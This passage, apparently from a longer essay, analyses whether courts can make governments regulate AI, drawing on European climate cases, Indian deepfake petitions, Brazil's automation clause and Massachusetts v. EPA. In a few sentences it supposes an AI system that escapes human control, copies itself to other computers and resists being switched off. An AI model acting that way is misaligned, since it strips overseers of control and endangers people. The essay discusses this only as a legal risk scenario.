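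The Court let Switzerland choose its own measures rather than ordering a particular cut in emissions. The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member governments, supervises compliance. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the Court of judicial activism and said the country was already doing enough. The government broadly agreed in August, citing new climate legislation, and objected to the ruling on associations. In March 2025 the Committee kept the case open and asked Switzerland to show how its framework quantified the country's emission limits. Enforcing a legally binding duty to protect people can therefore depend on years of political pressure.

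National courts can sometimes give more specific orders. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on Articles 2 and 8 to uphold an order that the Netherlands reduce its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In *Neubauer* (2021), the German Constitutional Court required parliament to plan for the years after 2030, because postponing most of the cuts would severely restrict people's freedom later. The court did not find that Germany had breached its constitutional duty to protect life.

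### Toxic waste and scientific doubt

Swiss officials accepted the science of climate change. In its next major environmental case, the Court faced more uncertainty about how a hazard had affected people. For decades, criminal groups and others dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in an area near Naples known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires. The area covers 90 municipalities and has about 2.9 million inhabitants.

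In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission that people were systematically burying hazardous waste, but the state kept his statements secret until 2013. A local health authority had reported in 1995 that cancer deaths had doubled in 35 municipalities. Nobody could say with certainty which cancers the waste had caused, and a prosecutor told a later commission that epidemiologists had not studied the effects on health.

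The Court held that the residents faced a sufficiently serious and imminent risk to life. They did not have to prove that pollution had caused a particular person's illness, because doubt about its precise effects did not remove the state's duty to protect them. Blackstone Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, describes this as a precautionary approach. The approach is sensible where the state has failed to investigate, because otherwise Italy could have used its own lack of research as a defence.

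*Putting Out Fires* (2025), from the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, reports that the judgment against Italy was the first in which the Court found a violation of the right to life in a case about environmental pollution. In an order unusually detailed for the Court, it gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform.

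The ruling has two limits that matter for AI. First, burning and burying toxic waste was known to be dangerous, and the scientific doubt that the Court accepted was only about how much harm the waste had done to particular people. Second, the Court refused to let associations sue for their members, because the rules in *KlimaSeniorinnen* applied only to climate change. Individuals had to show that they lived in the affected area, and the Court rejected complaints from those who had not.

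### What states owe one another

Like human rights courts, the International Court of Justice has considered a duty to regulate private companies. In July 2025 the court, which hears disputes between states and gives legal advice to United Nations bodies, unanimously advised that states have a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A government can breach that duty by failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions from private companies under its jurisdiction.

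The state is responsible for its own failure to exercise due diligence, not automatically for everything a company emits. The diligence required depends on factors such as the science, the seriousness of the risk and what the state is able to do. The judges also treated precaution as a guide to interpreting states' obligations.

If a government knows that a company on its territory is preparing to release an AI model that could cause disasters abroad, other states could similarly argue that due diligence requires that government to regulate the company. But the opinion is advisory, and it concerns environmental harm, for which states have developed a large body of treaties and custom. A person worried about AI could cite the opinion in a domestic court but couldn't bring a case before the International Court of Justice, because only states can.

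### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

The most detailed attempt to extend this body of law to AI comes from three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument proceeds roughly as follows:

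1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but a system with the wrong goals could escape human control and resist attempts to switch it off, and people might get only one chance to prevent it.
2. The precautionary principle applies to dangers of this kind. In the words of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but states and courts have since applied it to food, medicines and other risks to health.
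3. The principle can require action as well as permit it. In 2011 an international maritime tribunal treated precaution as part of due diligence, which states must exercise where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from private companies and even natural disasters. It therefore shouldn't matter whether a person, a company or an AI system that nobody controls does the killing.
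5. The danger does not have to be imminent. The *Osman* test suits a threat to one person, but the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, has extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats". Cases such as *Öneryıldız* likewise require protection from dangerous activities before anyone dies.
6. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and create a legal framework to control them, including for private developers.

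The argument avoids the problem of applying human rights law directly to AI companies when, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, human rights treaties mostly bind states. The state breaches the treaty by failing to regulate a company that creates the danger, even if the company itself does not breach it. Henry Shue's duty to protect has the same structure.

They also answer the objection that regulation would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, but he makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. For those, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks governments to choose the least costly effective measures. A state could follow that advice by requiring safety tests without stopping AI development.

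### Whether precaution is binding

The argument depends on precaution being a general principle of international law, which is not securely established. Druzin and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that the legal debate was "still ongoing" and that no international court had settled it. They also cite a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. They suggest a stronger reading, under which developers would have to prove their products safe before selling them, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal of the burden of proof from a precautionary approach.

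A European claimant may not need the general principle. After *Cannavacciuolo*, she can argue that the right to life itself requires some precaution, whatever the principle's status elsewhere. That makes the argument stronger in Strasbourg, but she also has to accept the limits that the judges there put on the right.

One of those limits is that the Court in *KlimaSeniorinnen* still required a "real and imminent" risk for the right to life to apply. For climate change, it read that phrase more loosely, to mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in time and place. An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly and soon, but a claimant would need evidence of that, and the severity of the harm would not be enough on its own.

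Druzin and colleagues try to loosen the requirement with *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years in the future. The islanders won under their rights to private life and to enjoy their culture, but the Committee found no violation of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. The same reasoning could defeat a claim about an AI system that might be built in 2036, so the case is weaker support than it appears.

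### A danger without an agreed probability

Climate claimants can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments disputed its findings. AI has no equivalent consensus. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, recorded that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible while others thought it likely.

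Governments have made some admissions that a claimant could use. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This shows they know about the danger, but it doesn't commit them to a view of how likely it is or to any particular rule.

Disagreement about the probability matters less for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, or 830 million expected deaths, and another puts it at 1 in a million, or 8,300 expected deaths. At $13 million for each death prevented, the usual American figure, even the lower risk would justify spending about $11 billion on a measure that reduced it by a tenth. Both experts could therefore support an inexpensive testing regime, but only the first would have much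 reason to support stopping all frontier development.

The calculation fails for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, so a court would first need a standard of plausibility, such as the one the German court used in the collider case. A claimant might meet it by describing a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus, or one that copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to stop it, and supporting each step with tests and expert evidence.

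If she succeeded, a court could most easily impose a duty to investigate. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son who lived near a gold mine could not prove that cyanide had made the son's asthma worse. The Court nevertheless held that Romania had violated Article 8 by failing to assess the mine's risks properly and inform the public. A state that had never examined the dangers of frontier models on its territory could face a similar complaint. The judges could rule on it without deciding which experts' probability estimates were right.

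### How much freedom the state would have

A duty to regulate doesn't determine how strict the rules must be. Switzerland had less freedom over its climate goals because states had already agreed to limit warming and reach net zero emissions. States have no comparable agreement on how much AI risk is acceptable. An EU government could cite the AI Act as evidence that it had met its duty, and even a country without such a law could cite its safety institute, voluntary tests and general product rules.

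The claimant would have a stronger case where the gap in regulation was obvious. If a government knew that a developer in its territory was training models with dangerous abilities, but no official had the power to see the test results or delay a release, she could argue that the government had no real regulatory framework. *Öneryıldız* supports that complaint because the Court looked for licensing and supervision as well as written laws. It offers less support to someone who thinks a regulator has set its safety threshold too high.

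The size of the danger would not remove the government's freedom to choose its policies. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court acknowledged that climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" but still left most policy conflicts to democratic politics. This is a serious obstacle to inferring a detailed legal duty directly from the possibility of extinction. Druzin and colleagues don't discuss the judgment.

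The Court also warned against transferring the law on ordinary pollution to climate change, and a government would say that the Court's climate reasoning doesn't transfer to AI either. But AI is in some ways closer to ordinary pollution than climate change is. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources, including basic activities such as heating and farming, whereas a small number of identifiable companies develop the most capable AI models. A state can inspect those companies much as it can inspect a chemical plant. The causal link between a state's failure to regulate and any later harm might therefore be easier to show than in a climate case.

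The people at risk from AI are harder to identify. Öneryıldız lived beside the tip, and the successful Italian applicants lived in the listed municipalities, but the danger from a model that anyone can use over the internet is not tied to a place. A person who lived near a laboratory that used AI to design viruses might have a better claim, because she could show a local danger as well as the general one.

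### From the state's duty to a person's claim

Even if states have the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe, people may not be able to enforce it. A resident of London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, might think the United Kingdom has violated her right to life by failing to pass a law on frontier AI. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets victims sue public authorities in British courts, but it excludes complaints that ministers failed to propose a law or that Parliament failed to pass one.

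She could still apply to Strasbourg, but she would have to show that she was a victim. The Court accepts complaints about a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances, and requires "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation will probably affect the applicant personally. In the climate case, it declined to treat everyone with a legitimate interest in ending the danger as a potential victim, since that would include nearly everybody. An AI safety charity couldn't bring the case for her under the climate rules, because *Cannavacciuolo* confines them to climate change.

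A person in Lisbon would have even less chance of making the United Kingdom regulate a London developer. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for environmental damage it allows to reach people abroad. The European court has taken a narrower view. On the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the effects of the other countries' emissions on people in Portugal did not alone give those countries jurisdiction over the applicants.

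The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, are outside the European system. The United States has joined the global treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors, but it hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. Americans can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Jessica Gonzales did so after the Supreme Court ruled against her, and in 2011 the Commission found that the United States had violated her rights and her daughters' rights by failing to protect them. But an American court would not enforce the Commission's recommendations.

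The law is more useful after a disaster that leaves survivors. Like Öneryıldız, a bereaved relative could point to a death, the activity that caused it and perhaps a warning that officials ignored. The state would also have to investigate and, where appropriate, punish those responsible. That prospect might encourage governments to regulate earlier.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

An AI treaty could fill some of these gaps. The Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, but signing does not bind a state to the treaty's full terms.

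The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. At the start of September 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* listed only the European Union's ratification, dated 15 May 2026. Even if four more parties had ratified the treaty on 1 September, it could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027.

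Once in force, it will require states to provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, including a way for people to complain to the competent authorities. But it ties these remedies to states' existing international obligations and their own legal systems. It creates no court and no international procedure for individual complaints. States report to one another on how they carry it out.

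The treaty also lets governments choose how to cover private developers. They may apply its main obligations to companies directly or address the risks by other suitable means. The European Union has declared that it will meet this requirement through the AI Act, so a resident of an EU country would depend on the remedies in EU law. Each state must consider whether to impose a ban or moratorium on certain uses of AI, but only those that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty doesn't mention human extinction.

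The AI convention may help a claimant most indirectly. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg court used the Paris Agreement to interpret the right to private life, although it had no authority to enforce that agreement. It could use the AI convention in the same way, as evidence that European states accept a duty to assess and reduce the risks of AI. But the AI convention has no measure of whether a country's rules are strict enough, whereas the Paris Agreement gave the judges a temperature goal against which to assess Swiss policy.

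## Petitions asking Indian courts to order AI rules

In India, the resident could sue without showing that she was a victim and without an association behind her. Several lawyers with no special injury have asked Indian judges to make the government regulate AI. The judges have questioned ministries and told a government committee whom to consult, but they have mostly left the rules to the government.

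### Suing on the public's behalf

Indian lawyers call this kind of case public interest litigation. It developed after the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. In 1979 a lawyer used newspaper reports to bring a case for prisoners in Bihar, some of whom had waited for trial longer than the maximum sentence for their alleged crimes. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Supreme Court of India held that any member of the public acting in good faith could sue over a public wrong, or on behalf of people too poor or disadvantaged to come to court themselves. Judges have also treated letters as petitions. They can turn away people who sue for publicity or to settle a private score, and sometimes fine them.

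Petitioners rely on Articles 32 and 226 of the constitution. Article 32 lets them go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right. Article 226 gives the High Courts, the top courts of the states, a wider power to enforce fundamental rights or act "for any other purpose". Both articles allow judges to issue mandamus. In AI cases, petitioners usually cite the rights to equality, free speech, and life and personal liberty, the last of which includes privacy.

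Even with relaxed standing, courts are limited in what they can order. The Supreme Court has held that judges can't tell a legislature to pass a particular law, or tell a ministry to make rules that a statute merely allows it to make. But in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), the Court filled a gap in the law without ordering Parliament to act.

That case followed an attack on Bhanwari Devi, who worked for a women's development programme in Rajasthan. In 1992 she tried to stop a child marriage and reported that several men had raped her in revenge. Women's groups asked the Supreme Court to protect women from sexual harassment at work, which no Indian statute specifically addressed. The judges wrote guidelines themselves, drawing on constitutional rights and a United Nations treaty on discrimination against women. Employers had to prohibit harassment and set up complaints committees,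 each headed by a woman and with women making up at least half of its members. The guidelines bound public and private employers until Parliament passed a statute in 2013.

People who want AI rules can argue that their rights are also at risk and that no statute protects them. But the government had agreed to the *Vishaka* guidelines through its senior lawyer, and the judges could understand a complaints committee without technical help. A petitioner who wants safety tests that the government opposes is asking the Court to do considerably more than it did in *Vishaka*.

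### Goswami's requests

In 2025 Narendra Kumar Goswami, a lawyer representing himself, asked the Supreme Court to take that step for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio that people make with AI. The judges copied out all his requests in the Supreme Court of India's *Narendra Kumar Goswami Versus Union of India & Ors* (2025). Among other things, he wanted them to:

- order the information technology ministry to make rules within 60 days requiring watermarks on all AI-generated images, audio and video, removal of deepfakes within 24 hours, and quarterly audits of AI platforms' algorithms;
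- set up a national AI regulator with a retired Supreme Court judge in charge;
- make the Election Commission approve political advertisements that use AI before anyone publishes them;
- order the home ministry to write a national protocol on AI threats within 90 days;
- appoint a five-member committee, under the court's supervision, to draft model AI legislation within 90 days and report back every quarter; and
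- declare that the failure to regulate deepfakes violated people's rights, and that the existing Information Technology Act was so inadequate that the Court should issue guidelines as it had in *Vishaka*.

Justices Surya Kant and Nongmeikapam Kotiswar Singh disposed of the petition on 16 May 2025 without ruling on Goswami's claims. They had learned that the Delhi High Court was already considering the same issues and had taken some effective steps, so they saw no need for a "parallel proceeding". They said Goswami could ask to join the Delhi case, and asked the judges there to hear him and consider his suggestions.

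This was sensible, since two courts could have given the ministry conflicting orders. But it moved the argument about *Vishaka* to a court with less power to act on it, because under the constitution only the Supreme Court's statements of law bind every other court in India.

### The Delhi deepfake cases

The Delhi case began in late 2023, soon after a deepfake put the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, asked the High Court to make the government regulate AI and block websites that offered deepfakes. At the first hearing, on 4 December, the judges doubted that they could do much. They said that regulation meant weighing the technology's harms against its good uses and was something "only the government with all its resources can do", according to Deccan Herald's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on PIL against deepfakes, AI* (2023). They still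 asked the government to respond.

Rajat Sharma, a well-known television journalist, brought a linked petition in May 2024. Fake videos were using his face and an AI copy of his voice to sell supposed treatments for diabetes and weight loss. According to ThePrint's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to journalist's plea*, he wanted the government to block deepfake software and appoint an official who would act on complaints within 12 hours, or within six if the deepfake showed a public figure. Under the American test, Sharma could claim a personal injury, while Rohilla's concern would look like a generalised grievance. The Delhi judges heard the two cases together. Kanchan Nagar, a professional model, brought a third petition about the commercial use of people's faces and artists' work.

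The judges grew impatient with the government but remained cautious about their own role. At the first hearing of Sharma's case, they told the government's lawyers, "You are not taking any action." That same month they disposed of a separate petition about deepfakes in the national election and asked the Election Commission to deal with the issue, according to Lokmat Times' *Delhi HC disposes of PIL on deepfake videos* (2024). At an August hearing in Rohilla's case, they urged the ministry to consider a law. BOOM's *Delhi High Court Urges Government To Regulate Deepfake AI Amid Growing Concerns* quotes them as saying, "We as an institution have some limitations."

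They also wanted to know what the government was doing. Its lawyer said full disclosure might not be feasible because the subject was sensitive, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi HC demands deepfake clarity from central government*. The judges didn't insist on details of any committee but did require a progress report.

In *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the Delhi High Court reproduced a status report that the ministry had submitted on 21 November 2024. The ministry had funded software to detect deepfakes, including a project on fake speech with a budget of about 4.8 million rupees (roughly $57,000), and some police agencies were testing a desktop program called FakeCheck. An advisory group on AI regulation had submitted its findings, which the government was still examining. The ministry had also formed a committee on deepfakes one day before the hearing.

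The judges then issued the most significant directions in the case, though none required the government to adopt a rule. They gave the government a week to name the committee's members. They told the committee to consider the petitioners' suggestions, study the law in places such as the European Union, and hear from platforms, telecoms companies, victims and websites that provide deepfakes. The committee was to report within three months if possible.

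By March 2025 the committee had met twice and wanted more time. Its discussions had shown that officials had no fixed definition of a deepfake. Meta told the committee that sophisticated users could easily remove watermarks and labels, and the phone companies Airtel and Vodafone said they only carried other people's content (ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise*). The judges allowed another three months and said they expected a report by the next hearing in July (The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report*, 2025).

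In May the Delhi High Court closed a petition from the broadcaster TV Today, which wanted rules on deepfakes and criminal penalties. The judges gave the company ten days to send its ideas to the committee and said it could ask to join the pending cases if necessary (Live Law's *Delhi High Court Closes TV Today's Plea Against Misuse Of Deepfake* (2025)). Nine days after the petition was closed, the Supreme Court sent Goswami to the same court. By then Rohilla's case was about a year and a half old, and the judges had not decided whether the absence of AI rules violated anybody's rights.

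Indian judges often keep a public interest case open like this, calling for reports and issuing further orders, a practice known as continuing mandamus. It addresses part of Judge Hurwitz's concern in *Juliana* about supervising a government plan, because the judges can start with small steps and stop when they think they have done enough. But a ministry can satisfy them for a long time by forming committees and asking for more time.

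### Licences for AI tools

In October 2025 another lawyer, Aarati Sah, asked the Supreme Court for something closer to what the resident wants. She sought a licensing system for AI tools, especially those that can imitate real people, faster removal of impersonations, and an expert committee on ethical standards. She argued that government inaction violated the rights to equality, freedom and life, according to Live Law's *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

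The Court disposed of the case on 4 December. Lawyers for Meta, one of the companies she wanted to make more accountable, told the judges that the ministry had published draft rules on AI-generated content in October. Surya Kant, by then Chief Justice, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi accepted that the government was "effectively" addressing the issues and saw no need to intervene "at this stage", according to Live Law's *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content* (2025).

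That answer addresses Sah's complaint about deepfakes better than her request for licences. The draft covered labelling synthetic content and did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. If a government can end a petition by starting work on a weaker rule, the petitioner may never find out whether the constitution requires the stronger one. But the judges had no obvious legal basis for preferring licences to labels, and the words "at this stage" leave room for another petition if the rules fail.

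In 2026, another petitioner asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court for a national deepfake law, compulsory watermarks, detection systems on large platforms and special rules for elections. The judges issued notices asking several ministries, Google, Meta and X to respond. Such notices start the argument and don't mean that the judges agree with the petitioner.

Goswami also returned to the Supreme Court, mainly over the government's own use of AI in areas such as welfare, policing and surveillance. He wanted an expert committee to write guidelines that would operate as law until Parliament legislated, similar to those in *Vishaka*. On 13 August 2026 the Chief Justice told him that the subject was highly technical and a matter of policy, adding, "We are not the experts." *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Court gave no opinion on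 the merits and left the government to consider his suggestions. Two days earlier, the Court had responded similarly to his request for a system to block threats, private information and illegal AI-generated content (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Union To Consider Plea*).

The Chief Justice's explanation is persuasive for bias audits and technical standards, but less so for the request Goswami pressed at the August hearing, that the government disclose the high-risk AI systems it was using or planned to use. Judges don't need to know how an algorithm works to order a ministry to list its AI systems. The court might have had other reasons to refuse, such as secrecy in policing, but it didn't examine them.

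The Supreme Court of India still makes general orders. In July 2026, in *Harshita Grover Versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), it temporarily banned people from posting recordings of court hearings online without permission, exempting recognised news outlets. When a petitioner asked it to regulate AI in the courts, it said it could handle the matter through its own administration (The Pioneer's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary, seeks suggestions*). Judges already run the courts and know how they work, so they need less help making rules for courts than for AI companies.

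### The Gujarat order

The strongest order in these cases came from the Gujarat High Court, where Vikas Vijay Nair had asked for a comprehensive system to control deepfakes. The government replied that India already had suitable rules and that the problem was platforms that didn't obey them. It said that one platform had formally answered only 13 of 94 official notices since 2024, although it had disabled 864 of the 1,160 web addresses the notices listed.

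The judges accepted this change of subject. In *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State of Gujarat & Ors* (2026), dated 10 April, the Gujarat High Court said the case now seemed to be about enforcing the existing rules. It ordered five platforms to join Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices, and to respond to the notices quickly.

A petitioner who asks for protection can therefore end up helping the state gain more control over speech. The Gujarat government suggested that officials be able to have content blocked immediately, with a hearing up to a month later, and that deepfakes be removable even if labelled as fake. Those powers could be used to stop fraud, but they could also be used to remove political satire. Goswami anticipated this and asked for an exception for satire and parody in his 2025 petition.

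In September the Supreme Court paused the Gujarat case while it considered the central government's request to move the case to the Supreme Court. It scheduled the request for 5 October. A government lawyer said the Court had already paused similar cases in other High Courts, according to Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026). Bringing the cases together could produce a national ruling, but it also stops the High Courts from trying different approaches.

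### Where the new rules came from

India adopted rules on synthetic media while these cases were under way. The ministry notified them on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later as amendments to its 2021 rules for online platforms. The Gujarat High Court recorded that platforms must label synthetic content prominently, attach identifying metadata, and use reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing illegal synthetic content. Platforms must take down unlawful material within three hours of an official notice.

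Goswami had asked for metadata and a 24-hour deadline, and the government adopted similar or stricter rules on both. It did not adopt his proposals for a national regulator or quarterly audits, or Sah's proposal for licences.

Some evidence suggests that the litigation influenced the government's work. The Delhi judges asked the government to consider setting up a committee before it created one, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench. They then told the committee to consider the petitioners' suggestions. The minutes of the committee's first meeting listed compulsory labels and watermarks among its areas of focus, and labels later appeared in the rules.

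But the government had begun working on AI regulation before any judge asked it to. It set up its advisory group on AI regulation in September 2023 and a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November, and announced that month that it would regulate deepfakes, all before Rohilla's first hearing in December. China already required labels on synthetic media, so the ministry could have got the idea for labels without the committee. When the Supreme Court closed Sah's case, it attributed the draft rules to consultations with stakeholders and didn't mention the litigation.

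The Delhi court made the ministry account for its work and brought the petitioners' ideas to the people studying deepfakes. But the court orders and news reports don't establish that the ministry would have written different rules, or written them later, if nobody had sued. A committee report that the ministry relied on in drafting would be better evidence of the lawsuits' influence than the sequence of events.

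Courts can press the government more directly than this without writing the rules themselves. The Wire reported that in November 2025 the Supreme Court asked the government to draft new rules for online content within four weeks and consult the public on them.

### A petition about frontier AI

These petitions concern deepfakes, online abuse and the government's use of AI, rather than the risk of people losing control of a frontier model. Judges find deepfakes easier to deal with than a catastrophe that might follow the release of a future model, because deepfakes are already causing harm and the possible remedies are familiar. For example, a judge can see Rajat Sharma's face in a fake advertisement and order somebody to take it down.

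A petitioner worried about that catastrophe could still cite *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), a case about pollution from tanneries. In that case, the Supreme Court made the precautionary principle part of Indian law and put the burden on developers to show that their activities were environmentally harmless. This is the stronger reading of the principle, but the petitioner would have to persuade the judges to extend it from pollution to software.

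A petitioner would also have to deal with the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on the Kudankulam nuclear power plant. People living nearby feared an accident like the one at Fukushima and wanted the plant stopped. The Court accepted that a very serious accident was possible, but it left the main decision to the government and refused to second-guess its nuclear policy or its experts. It did issue 15 directions on safety, including one requiring reports from the responsible agencies before the plant started operating.

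A petitioner concerned about frontier AI could hope for similar directions, perhaps an expert review or a public report on how the government assesses powerful models. A ban would be harder to get, and it couldn't stop a company from training a model in California.

In March 2024, without a court order, the ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after the industry objected. This suggests that even if a petitioner won a general order to regulate, the government might still give way to industry on the details.

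### A promised law in Brazil

Unlike the Indian petitioners, claimants in Brazil can cite a constitutional clause that has given workers a right to "protection from automation, as provided by law" since 1988. In 2022 the country's prosecutor general brought an action, ADO 73, in the Supreme Federal Court, arguing that Congress had violated the constitution by never passing a law to provide this protection.

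Brazil has a special procedure for such complaints, the direct action of unconstitutionality by omission. As in Montana, judges can rely on the constitution's text. However, only certain officials and organisations can bring the action, including the president, political parties and national unions, so a worker who lost her job to a machine couldn't bring it herself.

The remedy is also limited. When the court finds an omission, the constitution requires it to notify the legislature, and sets a 30-day deadline only for administrative bodies. The judges have sometimes gone further, as in 2019, when they extended the law against racism to cover homophobia and transphobia until Congress passed a statute, an approach similar to *Vishaka*. Judges would find it harder to supply protection from automation that way, because they would have to choose between measures as different as retraining, severance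 pay and limits on the machines.

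## Massachusetts v. EPA and the duty of an agency to decide

Indian judges mostly referred AI petitions to the government. In the United States, a resident can go to the government first, because federal law lets her ask an agency for a rule, requires the agency to answer, and sometimes lets her challenge a refusal in court. Environmental groups and states used this procedure to win *Massachusetts v. EPA*, probably the best-known American victory for people seeking government regulation of a danger everyone shares.

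### Asking for a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies work. It gives any "interested person" the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. If the agency refuses, it must promptly tell the petitioner and briefly explain why. The petitioner can then ask a court to set the refusal aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious", usually because the agency misread the law, ignored something important or gave reasons that don't make sense.

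A refusal to make a rule is easier to challenge than a refusal to enforce one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges can't ordinarily review a decision not to enforce. Refusals to make rules are rarer, depend more on law than on facts, and come with a public explanation that a judge can assess.

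Judges still defer heavily to the agency. A petitioner does best when new facts undermine an existing rule. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), a study for the Agriculture Department had found that devices allowed under the department's rules were injuring the legs of show horses. The department kept the rules unchanged and barely explained why, so a federal appeals court made it reconsider.

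### Nineteen groups and the Clean Air Act

In October 1999, 19 private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which provides that the agency "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress had replaced "endangers" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" in 1977 so that the agency could act before it was certain of the harm.

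EPA received more than 50,000 public comments and denied the petition in September 2003, almost four years after it was filed. It said that the Act gave it no authority over climate change, and that regulating would be unwise even if it had the authority. It argued that the link between greenhouse gases and warming was not certain enough, and that vehicle rules might weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries. It preferred voluntary programmes and more research. Massachusetts and 11 other states joined the challenge.

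The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the states by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had thought the travellers in *Lujan* had standing, wrote for the majority.

### Why Massachusetts could sue

Only one challenger needed standing, and Stevens concentrated on Massachusetts. He wrote that a state differs from a normal litigant because it gave up some powers when it joined the Union. Massachusetts can't invade Rhode Island to cut emissions there or negotiate a climate treaty with China, and federal law might override its own vehicle rules. Stevens concluded that the state deserved "special solicitude" when a court assessed its standing. Congress had also given challengers a right to contest EPA's refusal, so Massachusetts, like the neighbour of the planned dam, didn't have to prove that a proper decision would be in its favour.

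The state also had an ordinary injury. Sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres during the twentieth century, and Massachusetts owned much of its coastline, including dozens of parks and beaches. The injury counted even though other landowners were losing land as well.

EPA argued that vehicle standards would achieve nothing because growing emissions from China and India would outweigh any American cut. Stevens replied that agencies usually deal with large problems one step at a time, so if courts ignored small steps, they could hardly ever hear a challenge to regulation. American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and cutting those emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. The risk of catastrophe was "remote" but real, and an order that reduced it "to some extent" was enough for redressability.

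In a footnote, Stevens quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability has to be to establish standing. This helps a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe, because the size of the danger counts in her favour. But the view appears only in a footnote, and the coast in that case was already eroding. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court returned to asking whether a future injury was "certainly impending".

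Stevens also treated EPA's support for voluntary programmes as evidence against its position, since the agency would hardly have supported them if it thought that cutting emissions made no difference. The resident could make the same argument if the current administration, which has its own voluntary arrangements with AI developers, told a court that AI rules couldn't reduce the danger.

### The Chief Justice's dissent

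Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought the dispute belonged to Congress and the president. Because global warming harms "humanity at large", he doubted that anyone's injury from it could be particularised. He regarded the special treatment of Massachusetts as an implicit admission that the state couldn't pass the usual test for standing. He also argued that Congress had given states no more right to challenge EPA's refusal than it had given anyone else.

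Roberts also found the evidence unconvincing. One expert predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model of the coastline had an average error of about 30 centimetres. New American vehicles accounted for only a fraction of 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Roberts accused the majority of relying on lost land to show that Massachusetts had a personal stake, and then on global warming in general to show that a rule would help. He argued that nobody had explained why slightly lower emissions would probably save any of the state's land.

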